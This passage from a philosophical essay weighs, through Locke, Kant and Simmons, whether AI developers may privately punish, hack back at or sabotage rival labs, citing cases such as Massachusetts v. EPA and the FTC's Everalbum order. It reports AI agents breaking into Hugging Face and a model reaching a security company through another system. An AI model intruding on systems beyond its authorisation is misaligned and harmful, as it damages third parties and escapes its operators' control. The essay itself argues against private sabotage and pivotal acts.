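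Simmons's view threatens Kant's more than Locke's does. Locke thought that people give up the right to punish when they join a political society. Simmons argues in other work that hardly anybody has ever consented to a government. If so, few people have given up that right, and a careful developer's staff presumably still have it. On this view, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's engineers could have punished OpenAI by taking some of its machines offline, without going to a judge.

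A Kantian denies that the state's power is a collection of private powers. A foreigner in England comes under English law because he can't avoid affecting the people around him, and people who can't avoid affecting one another need a common judge, whether or not they have agreed to one. Kant describes the right to punish as a right that a ruler has against a subject (6:331). Equals can defend themselves against one another and demand their property back, but imposing a penalty as well requires a standing that equals lack.

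Simmons could fairly say that this assumes what it should prove. The better Kantian argument appeals to the defect in judgement. OpenAI says it intended no break-in. Anthropic's engineers might sincerely think that a week offline was a fair penalty, while OpenAI might just as sincerely think that it owed only an apology and some repairs. OpenAI would have no way to tell the punishment from another attack, and if it was innocent, it would be entitled to resist.

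Simmons can accept all of that as a description of the inconvenience and still hold that the right to punish exists. The underlying disagreement is about whether people need to consent before anyone has authority over them. Kant's answer is more convincing for AI, where honest experts disagree about nearly every fact a punisher would have to know. It is less convincing for a plain murder in a place with no government. If settlers on an empty island caught a killer, most of us would think they could lock him up, and a Kantian has to describe that as defence or as the beginning of a court.

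Neither Locke nor Kant would allow a developer to destroy a rival for what its next model might do. Locke allows punishment only for an offence already committed, and only in proportion to it, as far as "calm reason and conscience" dictate. He also lets people destroy someone who has shown a settled design on their lives, but a company that takes a 1% risk for profit has no such design.

### When the state knows and does nothing

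Poison Fountain's members think the law has come too late, and supporters of pivotal acts think it won't come at all. Both views raise the question of whether private people regain the right to act when officials know about a danger and do nothing about it.

When officials do nothing about a rival project, whether a careful developer has a real grievance depends on their reasons. They may have examined the rival's safeguards and decided they were good enough. A careful developer that overrides that decision because it disagrees is claiming the right to judge its own appeal. Often, though, officials haven't looked, or have looked and are afraid of the industry. The careful developer then has a real grievance, but against the state.

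American law has some remedies for that grievance. Courts can order federal agencies to take legally required action that they have unreasonably delayed. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), twelve states and several other plaintiffs sued the Environmental Protection Agency because it had declined to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the agency couldn't refuse for reasons unrelated to the Clean Air Act. The remedy is weaker for frontier AI because Congress hasn't passed a comprehensive law that an agency could fail to enforce.

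Locke would go further than Kant. He wrote that where judges openly twist the law to protect the violence of some party, the victims are back in a state of war, even though the courts still sit. Kant rejects a right of resistance, but he doesn't call every powerful gang a state. In his *Anthropology* (1798) he separates despotism, which has law and force without freedom, from barbarism, which has force alone (7:330–331). Ripstein argues in *Force and Freedom* that people under barbarism, such as the victims of the Nazi regime, have no rightful condition to respect. Private people could defend themselves if a government sold one AI company a licence to kill its critics, but a legislature that is slow to pass a safety bill falls far short of barbarism.

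A Kantian has to admit that forbidding sabotage could end very badly. The state might fail to act until a reckless developer's model killed everyone, when sabotage by a rival might have prevented it. But permitting sabotage could also end badly, because every developer could claim the same permission. The developer best at attacking others would then win, and nothing suggests that it would also be the most careful.

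If the rival works in a country whose government won't act, the careful developer still has no right to attack it. Kant thought that states were in a state of nature with one another, and he let a state act first if its neighbour was plainly preparing an attack (6:346), but that right belongs to the state. A company that hacked a foreign laboratory might start a conflict that its fellow citizens would have to fight without having voted for it. The company can bring its evidence to its own government, which can negotiate, restrict exports or seek a verifiable treaty.

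### One intrusion and three responses

Suppose a rival's agent gets into a careful developer's servers and starts copying a model. The developer's engineers could respond in three ways.

The engineers could stop the agent on their own machines by cutting the connection, cancelling the stolen passwords and shutting down the program it left running. Kant allows all of this, even if the program belongs to the rival, just as a shopkeeper may put a burglar's ladder out in the street without asking the burglar. The engineers should keep a record, since a court will need one.

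They could also follow the agent home and delete the stolen copy there, but Kant leaves its recovery to a court because they no longer hold it. Their position is still sympathetic, since the copy is theirs and the rival could duplicate it ten times before a judge could act. Although Locke says much about punishment, he agrees with Kant about people who live under a government. He says that a man may kill a robber who attacks him on the road, but must go to law against a thief who has already taken everything he owns.

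A counterattack might not even hit the right computers. Hugging Face announced its break-in four days before OpenAI linked the incident to its own models, so anyone who struck back before then would have been guessing at the target. Claude Mythos 5 had reached a security company through someone else's system, so anyone who traced its route back would have reached another victim first.

Counter-hacking of this kind could become rightful if public law permitted it. In 2017 Representative Tom Graves introduced a bill that would have let victims of hacking enter an attacker's computers for limited purposes, including destroying their own stolen files, if they told the FBI first. Congress never passed it. Kant could accept such a law if it applied to everyone and left a court to deal with mistakes, though the risk of harming bystanders is a good reason to leave counter-hacking to officials. In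 April 2021, for example, the FBI, with a court's permission, removed hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned servers across the United States.

There is a narrow case in between, in which the agent is still copying and the engineers can stop it only by crashing the machine it is working from. They would then be defending what they still held rather than recovering what they had lost. This would rarely happen, because they could nearly always unplug a cable instead.

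Finally, suppose the engineers had acted a week earlier, before any agent had touched their servers. They had read the rival's published test results, believed that its next model would be uncontrollable, and wiped its computers overnight. Kant would call them the aggressors even if they were right about the model, and the rival's guards could rightfully have used force to stop them. The engineers would also have destroyed the work of people who had never endangered anyone, such as a hospital that kept its records on the same machines.

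A public authority could have the same model deleted without wronging the rival, provided it acted under a law and gave the rival a hearing. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered something similar on a small scale in 2021, when it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent.
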